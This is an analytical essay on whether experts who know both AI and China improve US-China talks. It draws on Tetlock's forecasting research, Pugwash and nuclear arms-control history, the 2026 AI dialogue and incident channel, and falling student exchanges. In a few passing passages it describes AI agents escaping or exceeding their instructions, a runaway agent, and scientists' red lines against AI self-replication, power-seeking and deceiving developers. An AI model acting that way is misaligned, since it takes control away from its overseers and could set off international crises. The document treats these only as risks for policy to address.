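Sceptics can also point to the best-known test of expert political judgement, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock ran for almost twenty years. He recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and by 2003 he had collected 82,361 forecasts from them, inside and outside their own fields (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). Each expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government being weaker, about as strong or stronger after the next election (Collins, *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock and Dan Gardner count about 28,000 predictions in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), probably from the same data, since 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450.

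Tetlock scored the answers on calibration and discrimination. Calibration measures whether events that an expert rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Discrimination measures how much higher the expert's probabilities are for events that happen than for events that don't. Someone who always answers "one third" can be well calibrated but has no discrimination.

The experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than giving every outcome a one-third chance, and less accurate than assuming recent trends would continue. The experts did far better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates but barely better than well-informed people outside their field. They were no more accurate on their own subjects than on others, and specialist knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock called this overconfidence his major finding in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip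 Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*.

Tetlock called experts who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them foxes. Foxes made more accurate forecasts. When an event surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount required by probability theory, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Someone who knows two fields could still be a hedgehog, interpreting every event in both as proof that China is racing for AGI.

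These results apply most directly when a president asks an adviser for a prediction, such as how Beijing will respond to a new limit on chip sales. A well-read generalist might answer about as well as a China specialist, and a president would be unwise to trust either one's certainty. Averaging several independent forecasts would help, but that requires having several people to ask. Collins reports that the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs.

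Tetlock tested forecasting, but much of the work in a negotiation requires other knowledge, such as knowing that a draft Chinese law is unofficial or that a model passed a safety test under weak conditions. The economist Bryan Caplan pointed out that Tetlock's questions also left out absurd answers. An adviser may be most useful in rejecting a proposal that the other side would never consider. Tetlock's experts also answered a survey alone, with little at stake. There appears to be no comparable test of specialists who advise real negotiations.

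The comparison with informed outsiders also depends on where they get their information. Gardner and Tetlock thought that knowing more than an attentive reader of a publication like *The Economist* adds little to forecasting accuracy. On Chinese AI policy, such a reader relies on the few people who read the documents in Chinese and understand the technology. If those people stopped translating and explaining, the generalists' forecasts would probably get worse too. Tetlock's study gives good reason to distrust a specialist's confident predictions, but it is weak evidence that negotiators could do without specialists.

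### Talks as a way to gain information or time

A government can also join talks without wanting their intended outcome. It might instead want to learn about the other side's systems, or to delay the other side's hostile measures while it catches up. Americans usually suspect Beijing of this, but one of the clearest statements of such a plan comes from a former American official, Alexander Gray, who was Trump's National Security Council chief of staff. In *"Walking on eggshells"* (2026), an article on the trade truce with China, Gray says the truce gives the United States "time to harden ourselves" and to repair its military and industrial base.

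Two former Biden officials, Mira Rapp-Hooper and Ely Ratner, argue that Trump's concessions, which were meant to buy time, have instead emboldened China, according to the National Memo's *Trump Heads To Summit*. Zhao says that Beijing publicly denied its nuclear build-up partly to buy time.

The Trump administration has made concessions for the sake of good relations. Mint reports that before Trump's spring meeting with Xi, it paused planned tariffs, dropped penalties against Chinese companies that it considered security risks and curbed investigations of hackers linked to Beijing. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on the relationship after the November summit. All of this concerns the wider truce or Beijing's public denials. It makes the suspicion about AI talks reasonable, but it isn't evidence that either government has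 used them that way.

The risk of leaking information is more specific to AI. To warn China that an agent has escaped, American officials would have to describe some of what it did, which could reveal the model's capabilities or how its developer tried to contain it. Paul Triolo told VOA that whether the incident channel lasts will depend on how sensitive information is protected. This risk is partly a reason to send experts, because a delegation without technical knowledge could give away too much, or refuse to share harmless details that would have calmed the other side. Sam Bresnick of CSET suggests starting with how each country sees the risks, which would require sharing few secrets.

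### What would tell the two views apart

A link between expert involvement and successful talks would not show that the experts caused the success. Governments tend to send their best people to talks they already want to succeed, so the link could simply reflect what the leaders wanted.

A serious AI incident affecting both countries would be more informative, especially if it happened while relations were bad. Suppose officials first blamed the other government, a specialist showed them that an AI agent had exceeded its instructions, and the president then dropped a planned retaliation. That would be strong evidence that joint expertise matters. If the specialist was right and the president retaliated anyway, the sceptics would have the better case. Historians would need a record of what officials believed before and after the specialist briefed them, which governments may keep secret for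 decades.

An experiment could give an earlier answer. Researchers could decide whether an ambiguous AI attack was accidental or deliberate, then present it to teams of former officials. They would randomly assign a dual specialist to some teams and a well-read generalist to the others, and compare how often each type of team identified the cause and what responses it chose. If the specialists' teams did no better at identifying the cause, Tetlock's result would extend to crisis advice. If they identified it more often but their leaders chose the same responses as the other teams' leaders, training more specialists would not be enough to prevent escalation.

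## What expert contacts have achieved, from nuclear arms control to the AI talks of 2026

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, so the best evidence on whether experts change outcomes comes from past meetings. That evidence is uneven, because participants wrote many of the accounts and governments rarely explain why they changed position. Still, in most cases we know who attended and what the governments did afterwards, and can make a reasonable guess about what would have happened without the meeting.

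### Soviet scientists and missile defence

In July 1957, 22 people, nearly all scientists, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Seven were American and three Soviet. The Pugwash conferences that followed became a regular unofficial meeting place for scientists from the two countries. These scientists knew much more about nuclear weapons than about each other's politics. Several of the Americans had worked on the atomic bomb or advised the White House, and the Soviet scientists were senior enough to report to their own government.

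One early idea from Pugwash reached the American and Soviet leaders within months but still failed. Washington and Moscow wanted to ban nuclear tests but could not agree on how to detect underground ones. At a conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed, automatic earthquake recorders in both countries. By December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering President Kennedy such stations in a letter, along with two or three inspections a year. He believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said that would be enough. Dean denied it, and Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The scientists had found a technical proposal that both sides could discuss, but a conversation between two experienced diplomats had created a new misunderstanding. The treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by leaving underground tests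 out of the ban.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler made a larger claim for experts in a 1992 article in *International Organization*. He argued that a network of American scientists and strategists worked out the theory behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. In his account, the network persuaded officials in Washington, then spread the theory to Soviet scientists at Pugwash and similar meetings. He called such a network an epistemic community, meaning a group of experts who share an explanation of a problem and want governments to act on it.

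The theory applied the security dilemma to missile defence. Suppose a country expects 100 of its warheads to survive a surprise attack, and its rival builds defences that can stop 80 of them. Only 20 would get through, so the first country builds at least 80 more warheads. The rival has then paid for a defence that leaves it no better protected. Until the extra warheads are ready, the rival may be more tempted to strike first.

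Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented this argument at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in early 1964. Their Soviet colleagues were unconvinced, since it seemed odd to object to a weapon that only shoots down other weapons. A smaller group continued to discuss the subject, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty on the American side and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, on the Soviet side. Doty's team also included Marshall Shulman, one of the specialists on the Soviet Union whom American universities had trained after the war, so it had expertise in both the weapons and the Soviet Union.

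Progress was slow. In June 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected the argument when Defense Secretary Robert McNamara put it to him in person. But formal talks opened in November 1969, and in May 1972 each country agreed to defend no more than two sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each.

The order of events fits Adler's account, but Moscow had other reasons to sign. Its defences were expensive and could not cope with missiles carrying several warheads. The US Senate had also saved an American defence system by a single vote in 1969, so Soviet leaders had a programme they wanted to stop. At least one Soviet scientist reached the same view without attending the meetings. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, urged the leadership in July 1967 to accept an American proposal to freeze missile defences. His secret work kept him away from foreign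 scientists, although he could have read their arguments.

Moscow would probably have wanted some limit on American defences by 1970 even without the Pugwash meetings, but it is less clear that it would have accepted a strict limit on its own defences. Adler argued that scientists shaped what the two governments thought they were negotiating about, while politicians decided when to use the idea. That seems about right. The treaty came at least eight years after the Udaipur paper.

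### Weapons scientists from the United States and China

The Chinese physicist Zhou Peiyuan attended the first Pugwash conference, but China then stayed away from about 1960 until the mid-1980s. Regular contact on nuclear weapons came through the US National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government. Its Committee on International Security and Arms Control, founded in 1980, began meeting Chinese scientists in 1988. The American members included physicists who had designed weapons or advised presidents. Some of the Chinese scientists came from the academy that designs China's warheads, so they knew things that Chinese diplomats did not.

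The biggest result one might credit to such contacts is China's signature of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban would leave China with far less data for improving its weapons. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, argued in *Social States* (2008) that military interest alone does not explain the decision well. He stressed China's concern for its image and the growth of a Chinese arms-control community, partly through contact with foreigners. The experts may therefore have helped, but dozens of countries were also pressing China to sign, and it finished a last series of tests first. Nobody can say how much the academy's meetings contributed.

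It is easier to credit the academy talks with a smaller achievement, the English-Chinese glossary of about 1,000 nuclear security terms that the American committee and its Chinese partners published in 2008. The word "deterrence" shows why a glossary was useful. Its usual Chinese translation, *weishe*, suggests using threats to force someone to do something, and Chinese writers long described it as something that other nuclear powers did and China did not. An American who said that both countries practised deterrence could sound as if he was accusing China of blackmail. A glossary can help interpreters anticipate this difference in meaning, though it can't remove it.

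The glossary would not have existed without people who knew both the physics and the two languages. Its effect, if any, on government decisions is unknown. China later led the five officially recognised nuclear powers in producing their own glossary, released in 2015. The unofficial version may have shown governments what was useful, or they might have written one anyway.

The closest contact was between the weapons laboratories. From the mid-1990s, with the approval of both governments, staff from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia worked with their Chinese counterparts on export controls, verifying a test ban and keeping track of nuclear material. In July 1998, at an institute in Beijing, they demonstrated a system for guarding and accounting for such material. This work could keep plutonium from going missing, and only people with hands-on experience could have done it.

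The exchanges stopped within a year. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox concluded that China had stolen American warhead designs, and published most of its report in May 1999. Researchers at Stanford criticised the committee's evidence. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 offences. After nine months in jail, he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret data. By then few American officials would have defended the exchanges in public.

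The two governments opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing in 2016, 18 years after the demonstration. The gap suggests that progress had depended on the laboratory staff, but it doesn't prove this, because the quarrel that ended the exchanges would have delayed most other ways of doing the same work.

### Unofficial talks on AI

In 2019 the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy started a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led one side, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the other. Former officials and military officers met with people who understood the technology, so the group had joint expertise even if few of its members had it individually. In December 2020 Allen and Fu argued together in the magazine *Noema*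 that the two countries could begin to limit the dangers of military AI despite their rivalry.

This group had been discussing military AI for five years when Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in 2024, so dialogues of this kind plausibly deserve some of the credit Edelman gives them. Showing how much would require the notes of the officials who drafted the statement.

Brookings and Tsinghua also published a glossary of AI terms in both languages. The need for one was still clear in November 2026, when Xi spoke to Trump about AI in Shenzhen. In the English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants the two countries to guard against the "security risks" of AI. The party newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), translated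 the same remark as "safety risks". Both are probably translating *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security. The difference suggests that the glossary has not yet had much effect on official translation.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are closer to Pugwash, since most of the participants are scientists. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Bengio, Hinton and Yao have each won the Turing Award, the most important prize in computer science. The first meeting was at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

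In Beijing the participants agreed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek to unduly increase its own power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its developers. In Venice they proposed that national safety authorities report incidents to one another and agree in advance on what to do in an emergency. In Shanghai they asked governments to make developers show that their most advanced systems are safe before deploying them, and to set limits that outsiders can verify.

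Some of this later appeared in official policy. China's revised safety framework of September 2025 covers loss of control and AI help with weapons, and in 2026 the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents. But Western companies and governments had published similar lists of dangers by 2025. Washington and Moscow had set up a hotline in 1963, so officials could have thought of one for AI without the meeting in Venice. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 also gave them a much more immediate reason to want one.

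The scientists showed that prominent researchers in China were willing to sign a public statement about loss of control. This matters to the debate over whether Chinese concern about AI safety is sincere, and a Western official could not easily have learned it from government documents. It is weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept, because scientists who sign a statement commit only themselves.

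### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration and the party's foreign affairs office.

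So technology officials led the American delegation, and a specialist on the United States led the Chinese one. Both choices were defensible, and the Chinese delegation included most of the civilian agencies with a stake in AI. But the delegation leaders seem to have come for different reasons. The White House said afterwards that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Beijing said it had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The governments published no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

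The presidents' statement on nuclear weapons came six months later, in Lima. American officials had wanted something like it since before the California meeting, so it took more than a year to agree on a single sentence. It required no new American policy, because the United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The hard part was getting Beijing to discuss its nuclear forces at all. In July 2024 Beijing had suspended official arms-control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan, and in September it declined to endorse a declaration on military AI that about 60 other countries supported in Seoul.

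This is probably the best AI case for the value of expert contact. Official nuclear talks were frozen, yet the same commitment appeared in each government's published account of the meeting. Unofficial discussions could continue during the freeze and let Chinese participants learn what the Americans wanted without conceding anything. Another explanation is that Biden wanted a result before he left office, and Xi could give him one without giving up much, since China had no declared plan to let a machine launch its missiles. Without the dialogues, the two presidents might still have agreed on something, though perhaps in vaguer words.

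### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

In 2026 leadership of the talks passed to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who are both primarily responsible for trade. In September they met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, joined by the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer. *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reports that a trade truce about to expire came first on the agenda.

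According to the financial news site Wallstreetcn, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry described what followed as the first dialogue on AI *within the trade consultations*. UDN later shortened this to the first AI dialogue between the two countries, which wrongly implies that they had not already discussed AI in Geneva.

Bessent used to manage a hedge fund, and He Lifeng is an economist who once ran China's planning commission. They have much more authority than the delegation leaders in Geneva had, but neither has a background in AI, and it is mostly unknown who advises them on it. According to UDN, their teams were still working out the agenda and the list of participants in November, partly online. Asia Society's warning that Bessent's staff is small therefore can't be checked against a list of names.

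The two governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel after Xi's visit to Washington in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes both texts, which differ slightly. The November statements differ more.

| Point | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
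| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans take part in military decisions (Bessent, on television) | AI always remains under human control (Xinhua) |

Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", or SI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the State Council's English text keeps "AI". Many researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than any human. Someone who took the American term literally could conclude that the channel covers only systems that do not exist yet, and not a break-in by an ordinary AI agent.

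Neither text defines an incident. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned agents behaving in uncontrolled ways and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to the news site Arab48. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident could be an accident during AI research or a deliberate attack that uses AI. She thought anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly. Paul Triolo pointed out that each government first needs a rule requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot warn the other about something it has not heard of. As of mid-November, EconoTimes had found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

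Trump also set limits on what the talks could do. He wrote before the summit that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports. Bessent took a somewhat broader view in a speech on 10 November, saying the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His aim is close to the argument for joint expertise.

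Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced the understanding on military AI in an interview, describing it in more than one way. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and also that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A Reuters report in The Straits Times gives another version, that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

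These are different rules. Under the first, a person would have to take part each time a drone's software picks a target. Under the last, a commander could approve an operation in the morning and leave the software to pick targets all day. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article on the announcement, raises the same question and notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that late in November neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance.

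In 2024, after more than a year of work, officials produced a narrow commitment that both governments put in writing. In 2026 the presidents reached a much wider one at a single meeting, and only the American side has described it. This is what we would expect if expert preparation mainly makes agreements more precise. But the comparison involves just two agreements, and the subject was harder the second time. Both armed forces already use AI in many ways, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. No team of experts might have been able to write a precise rule on that subject.

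Choosing trade officials also has drawbacks. Mint reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote new limits on China's access to AI chips in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent's department was restricting China's AI industry while preparing to discuss AI safety with Beijing. This gives him something to bargain with, but makes it harder for Chinese officials to believe that a question about model testing is only about safety. The AI talks could also collapse if the trade truce does. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

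UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed their next AI dialogue for the 27th, apparently of November. Neither government appears to have published an account of that session. The 2026 talks have so far produced a forum and a promise to build a channel. Nothing on record shows that experts brought about either one. The summer's incidents and both leaders' desire for a successful summit seem enough to explain them.

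### What the record can prove

Governments usually allow dialogues when relations are already good enough for them, which can make useless talks look effective. Imagine 20 years of relations, ten good and ten bad. The governments reach an agreement in half of the good years and in none of the bad ones, and dialogues have no effect at all. Suppose they permit a dialogue in eight of the good years and two of the bad ones. Then:

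years with a dialogue: 8 × ½ + 2 × 0 = 4 agreements in 10 years

years without one: 2 × ½ + 8 × 0 = 1 agreement in 10 years

Dialogues would appear to make agreement four times as likely even though they had no effect. Counting the treaties that followed meetings therefore doesn't show whether the meetings helped. The surviving record makes this problem worse, because historians study dialogues that led to treaties rather than those that soon petered out.

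Some of the cases partly avoid this problem. The first Pugwash meeting took place when relations were poor, and the nuclear statement of 2024 came while official arms-control talks were suspended. Tracing a particular idea also helps, rather than counting agreements. The argument against missile defence appears in an American paper in 1964, in Soviet objections to it, and then in a treaty that both sides signed. That sequence is harder to explain by good relations alone, although Sakharov's letter shows that the idea could also reach Moscow by another route.

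These cases provide reasonably good evidence that experts can work out ideas and wording years before leaders want them, but weaker evidence that leaders needed that help. They provide no evidence for the claim that matters most for the incident channel, that someone with joint expertise can stop officials from misreading an AI incident during a crisis. The scientists at Pugwash had years to persuade their Soviet colleagues, while an official who receives an alert about a runaway agent may have an hour to interpret it.

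## Why fewer Americans and Chinese gain first-hand knowledge of the other country

An official with an hour to interpret an alert has to rely on what colleagues already know about the other country. People learn much of this by living there, and fewer now do. The number of Americans studying in China for credit at their home colleges fell from 11,639 in the 2018/19 academic year to 1,749 in 2023/24. The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by almost a third since 2019/20, though it is still above 250,000.

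### The Education Trust's warning

*America's China Talent Challenge* (2026) forecasts that the United States could run critically short of China specialists within a decade. A working group of the US-China Education Trust (USCET) published the report in March. David Lampton, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the group, whose eight members included a former State Department coordinator for China and a former senior CIA official. Between September 2025 and January 2026, they consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals, including the FBI, several universities and China's Ministry of Education. Most of the group also travelled to Beijing in December.

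The number of Americans studying in China dropped from about 11,000 in 2019 to fewer than 2,000 a year, most of them undergraduates on short programmes. If this continues, today's specialists will probably retire without replacements.

Consultations like these can show why programmes closed, but they can't measure a shortage. The group published no count of existing specialists, no retirement rate and no estimate of how many the country needs, so its forecast is the judgement of people who know the field well. The organisations behind the work also have a stake in the field. The Trust exists to promote exchange, and the US Embassy in Beijing, which paid for the work, struggles like other government offices to recruit people who know China.

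The forecast seems too pessimistic about the total number of Americans who will have lived in China, and perhaps too optimistic about AI. Roughly 100,000 Americans studied in China between 2011 and 2019. Someone who was 21 in 2011 will be 46 in 2036, so the United States will still have plenty of people who once lived in China. Few of them will be in their twenties and early thirties, however, and many of the older ones will remember a more open China. In AI the gap has already opened. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and only 469 Americans studied in China for academic credit that academic year, so very few American students were there to see how Chinese companies and officials reacted.

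### What the figures count

Figures for students going in both directions usually come from Open Doors, an annual count by the Institute of International Education and the State Department. The table combines Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) with the newest figure for Chinese students, from *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students in 2025-2026 School Year* (Childs, 2026).

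| Academic year | Americans studying in China | Chinese students in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2018/19 | 11,639 | 369,548 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 | 372,532 |
| 2020/21 | 382 | 317,299 |
| 2021/22 | 211 | 290,086 |
| 2022/23 | 469 | 289,526 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 | 277,398 |
| 2024/25 | – | 265,919 |
| 2025/26 | – | 254,458 |

The American figures are a year behind the Chinese ones. Childs, announcing the November 2026 edition for the institute, reports that 313,824 Americans studied abroad in 2024/25 but gives no number for China. The figure of "fewer than 2,000" quoted throughout 2026 is therefore about two years older than it sounds. *Fewer US students are studying in China* (2026), a news report from July, gives it as the number for 2026.

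The number of Americans studying in China fell to a low of 211 in 2021/22 and had risen eightfold by 2023/24. That was still only 15% of the level before the pandemic, and about 12% of the record of nearly 15,000 in 2011/12. The PIE News' *US to face "critical shortage" of expertise on China* (2026) describes the number as reaching new lows, but it could be well above 2,000 in late 2026 and still be far below both earlier levels.

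Open Doors also uses a narrow definition, counting only US citizens and permanent residents who receive credit from their home institution (Martel 2024, *U.S. Student Mobility Trends to China*). It therefore leaves out Americans who take a whole degree at a Chinese university and graduates who move to Beijing to learn the language. China's education ministry, which uses a broader definition, counted about 21,000 Americans in 2018, almost twice as many as Open Doors. So 1,749 is too low as a count of all the Americans who were learning in China, but it is still a fair guide to how sharply the number fell.

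### Short visits and long stays

A student on a three-week summer course and one who stays all year each add one to the Open Doors total. Of all the Americans who studied abroad in 2024/25, 62% went over the summer or for eight weeks or less. If the same share applied to China in 2023/24, then:

1,749 × 38% ≈ 660 students on longer stays

Even these students are mostly beginners. The Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows about 88 weeks of full-time classes to reach a professional level of Mandarin. An eight-week course is less than a tenth as long. The July report opens with Peter Boehm, a student who started Mandarin at high school and chose Middlebury College in Vermont for its Chinese programme before spending five months at a university in Beijing in 2026. He would usually also need a graduate degree and at least a year of research in China to become a specialist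 in Chinese politics.

The Chinese government has tried to bring Americans back, but mainly for short trips. In 2023 it began to subsidise visits by school and college students, which usually last one to three weeks, according to USCET. *Should young Americans study in China?* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi has since called for 100,000 young Americans to come, and that some American China watchers doubt the benefits are worth the risks to students.

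If all 100,000 visitors came for two weeks each, they would spend a total of 200,000 weeks in China, enough for 2,000 people to stay almost two years each. That many long stays would transform the supply of specialists. The working group doesn't expect the short trips to affect it directly in the short or medium term, though some of the visitors would presumably take up Chinese afterwards.

### Why Americans have not gone back

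China closed its borders to most foreigners in March 2020 and did not fully reopen until January 2023. The closure explains the lowest figures, but not why so few Americans went in 2023/24. By then, American study abroad overall had recovered to about 86% of its 2018/19 level. Students from other countries had also returned to China. *China attracts 380,000 intl students as its global education appeal grows* (Zou, 2026) gives an official total for 2024/25 that is 77% of the roughly 492,000 the ministry reported for 2018. The article appeared in state media, and outsiders can't easily check the number, but the gap between 77% and the 15% for Americans is too large to be explained by differences in definitions.

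Some American students went to China's neighbours instead, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all received record numbers of them in 2024/25. The number of American students in China was already falling before the pandemic, dropping by about a fifth between 2011/12 and 2018/19.

One reason is that the US government has stopped sending Americans to mainland China through five main programmes listed by the working group. Critical Language Scholarships paid for intensive summer courses, and a similar programme served high-school students. Boren awards funded longer language study in return for at least a year of government work. Fulbright grants supported graduates and scholars, and Peace Corps volunteers taught in Chinese colleges for two years.

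Politics ended at least two of the programmes that the group says closed during the pandemic. The Peace Corps announced in January 2020 that it would leave China, after senators had complained about helping a rival. That July, Trump ended the Fulbright exchange with China in an executive order responding to Beijing's new security law for Hong Kong. The end of the pandemic therefore did not remove the reasons for ending either programme.

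The five programs together probably sent only hundreds of people a year to China, so they explain little of the fall in the Open Doors total. They matter much more for the supply of specialists, because several paid for long stays and the Boren awards led directly to government jobs. The Chinese government also offers scholarships, but many American students are reluctant to take its money.

American universities have also cut back. Many either never reopened the China programmes they suspended in 2020 or moved them to Taiwan, as Harvard did with its summer language course. Some states have passed laws that restrict or forbid dealings with China. In response, public universities in those states have cancelled study trips, and some have even banned orders for Chinese books and datasets. Private universities are freer to continue, so a student's chance of going to China increasingly depends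 on where she enrolled. Many students also stay away because they fear that time in China would prevent them from getting a security clearance.

These cuts can reinforce one another. Centres and joint campuses that American universities run in China, such as NYU Shanghai and the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, need enough students to cover their costs. When fewer students come, the centres are harder to justify to a university's accountants or a state legislature, and if they close, later students have fewer places to study. The working group found that several were under pressure to shrink or close.

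### What China allows researchers to do

Beijing limits more advanced research. It has refused visas to some American scholars because of what they study, and the working group believes that such obstacles are deliberate. Scholars who do get in find more censorship, less official data and archives they can no longer use. China has also stopped a small number of foreigners from leaving, which frightens many other researchers, as well as parents and university administrators.

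The best figures on how often China scholars are questioned or obstructed in their research come from a 2018 survey of more than 500 of them by Sheena Chestnut Greitens and Rory Truex. About 9% said the Chinese authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for questioning, in the previous ten years. Of those who used archives, 26% had been denied access at least once, while about 5% of researchers had had trouble getting a visa. The survey may have missed people who had given up on China or had chosen a safer topic. Conditions have tightened since then. In 2023, for example, CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from dissertations and statistical yearbooks.

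According to USCET's *Event recap* of the launch of the working group's findings, however, the Stanford political scientist Jean Oi said that scholars with strong personal contacts still do important research, especially on provincial and local government. She added that advanced researchers face much tighter limits than undergraduates, a difference that people often ignore in public debate.

Oi's distinction helps in weighing the causes. The Chinese government is eager to host American undergraduates, and the main obstacles to their spending a term in Beijing are on the American side. A doctoral student who wants to interview Chinese officials about policy may have funding and her university's approval and still learn little, because China won't let her in or officials won't talk to her. Restoring American programmes would therefore help undergraduates more than doctoral researchers. The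 working group concentrated on what the United States can change, so readers of its findings could easily underestimate the Chinese restrictions on research.

Closed Chinese archives hinder AI policy researchers less than historians, because Chinese companies publish models and technical papers that anyone in Washington can access. But researchers cannot learn from documents which ministry won an argument over a draft rule, or whether a company's safety team has any influence. Chinese officials and engineers used to explain such things in informal conversations, but doing so is now riskier for them.

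The working group covered only the social sciences and humanities, so it did not look at Americans who want to study computer science in China. A year in a Beijing AI laboratory would come closer to training in joint expertise than almost any other stay, but universities' research security rules are strictest in computer science and AI.

### Chinese-language classes

Fewer Americans are also studying Chinese, the step that comes before a long stay in China. The Modern Language Association, which surveys American colleges, counted about 61,000 enrolments in Chinese classes in autumn 2013, 53,000 in 2016 and 46,000 in 2021, a fall of about a quarter in eight years.

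Enrolment in all foreign languages taken together fell by about a quarter, so bad relations with China are not the obvious reason that fewer Americans studied Chinese. But American students had not lost interest in East Asia, since enrolment in Korean rose from about 12,000 to 19,000 over the same period, probably helped by Korean music and television. Enrolment in Chinese had also grown quickly in the 2000s, when China was becoming a place to build a career.

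These enrolments far exceed the number of specialists the country could need, but most students in an introductory class never learn to read a policy document. Even if one in a hundred of the 2021 enrolments led to professional fluency, that would produce about 460 people, who could choose business, law, teaching or any other career. The shortage more likely arises after the first year or two of classes, when students who want to go further look for a way to live in China.

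### Chinese students in the United States

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen every year since 2019/20, from 372,532 to 254,458. Undergraduates account for most of the drop. Their number fell from about 148,000 to 75,000, while the number of graduate students fell from about 137,000 to 114,000, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026), a Chinese article on the decline in students going to the United States. About 61,500 of the current total have already graduated and are working under the Optional Practical Training program, so fewer than 200,000 are still studying.

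American visa policy is one cause. Since 2020 a presidential order has kept out some graduate students and researchers who have worked or studied at institutions that the US government links to the Chinese military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" the visas of certain Chinese students. The administration later backed off during trade talks, according to Migration Information Source, the online journal of the Migration Policy Institute, and Trump has since spoken of admitting 600,000 Chinese students. But the threat came just as students were applying for visas. From May to August 2025 Chinese students received 40,034 of the main type of student visa, 34% fewer than a year earlier, according to Caixin's news report *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减* (2026).

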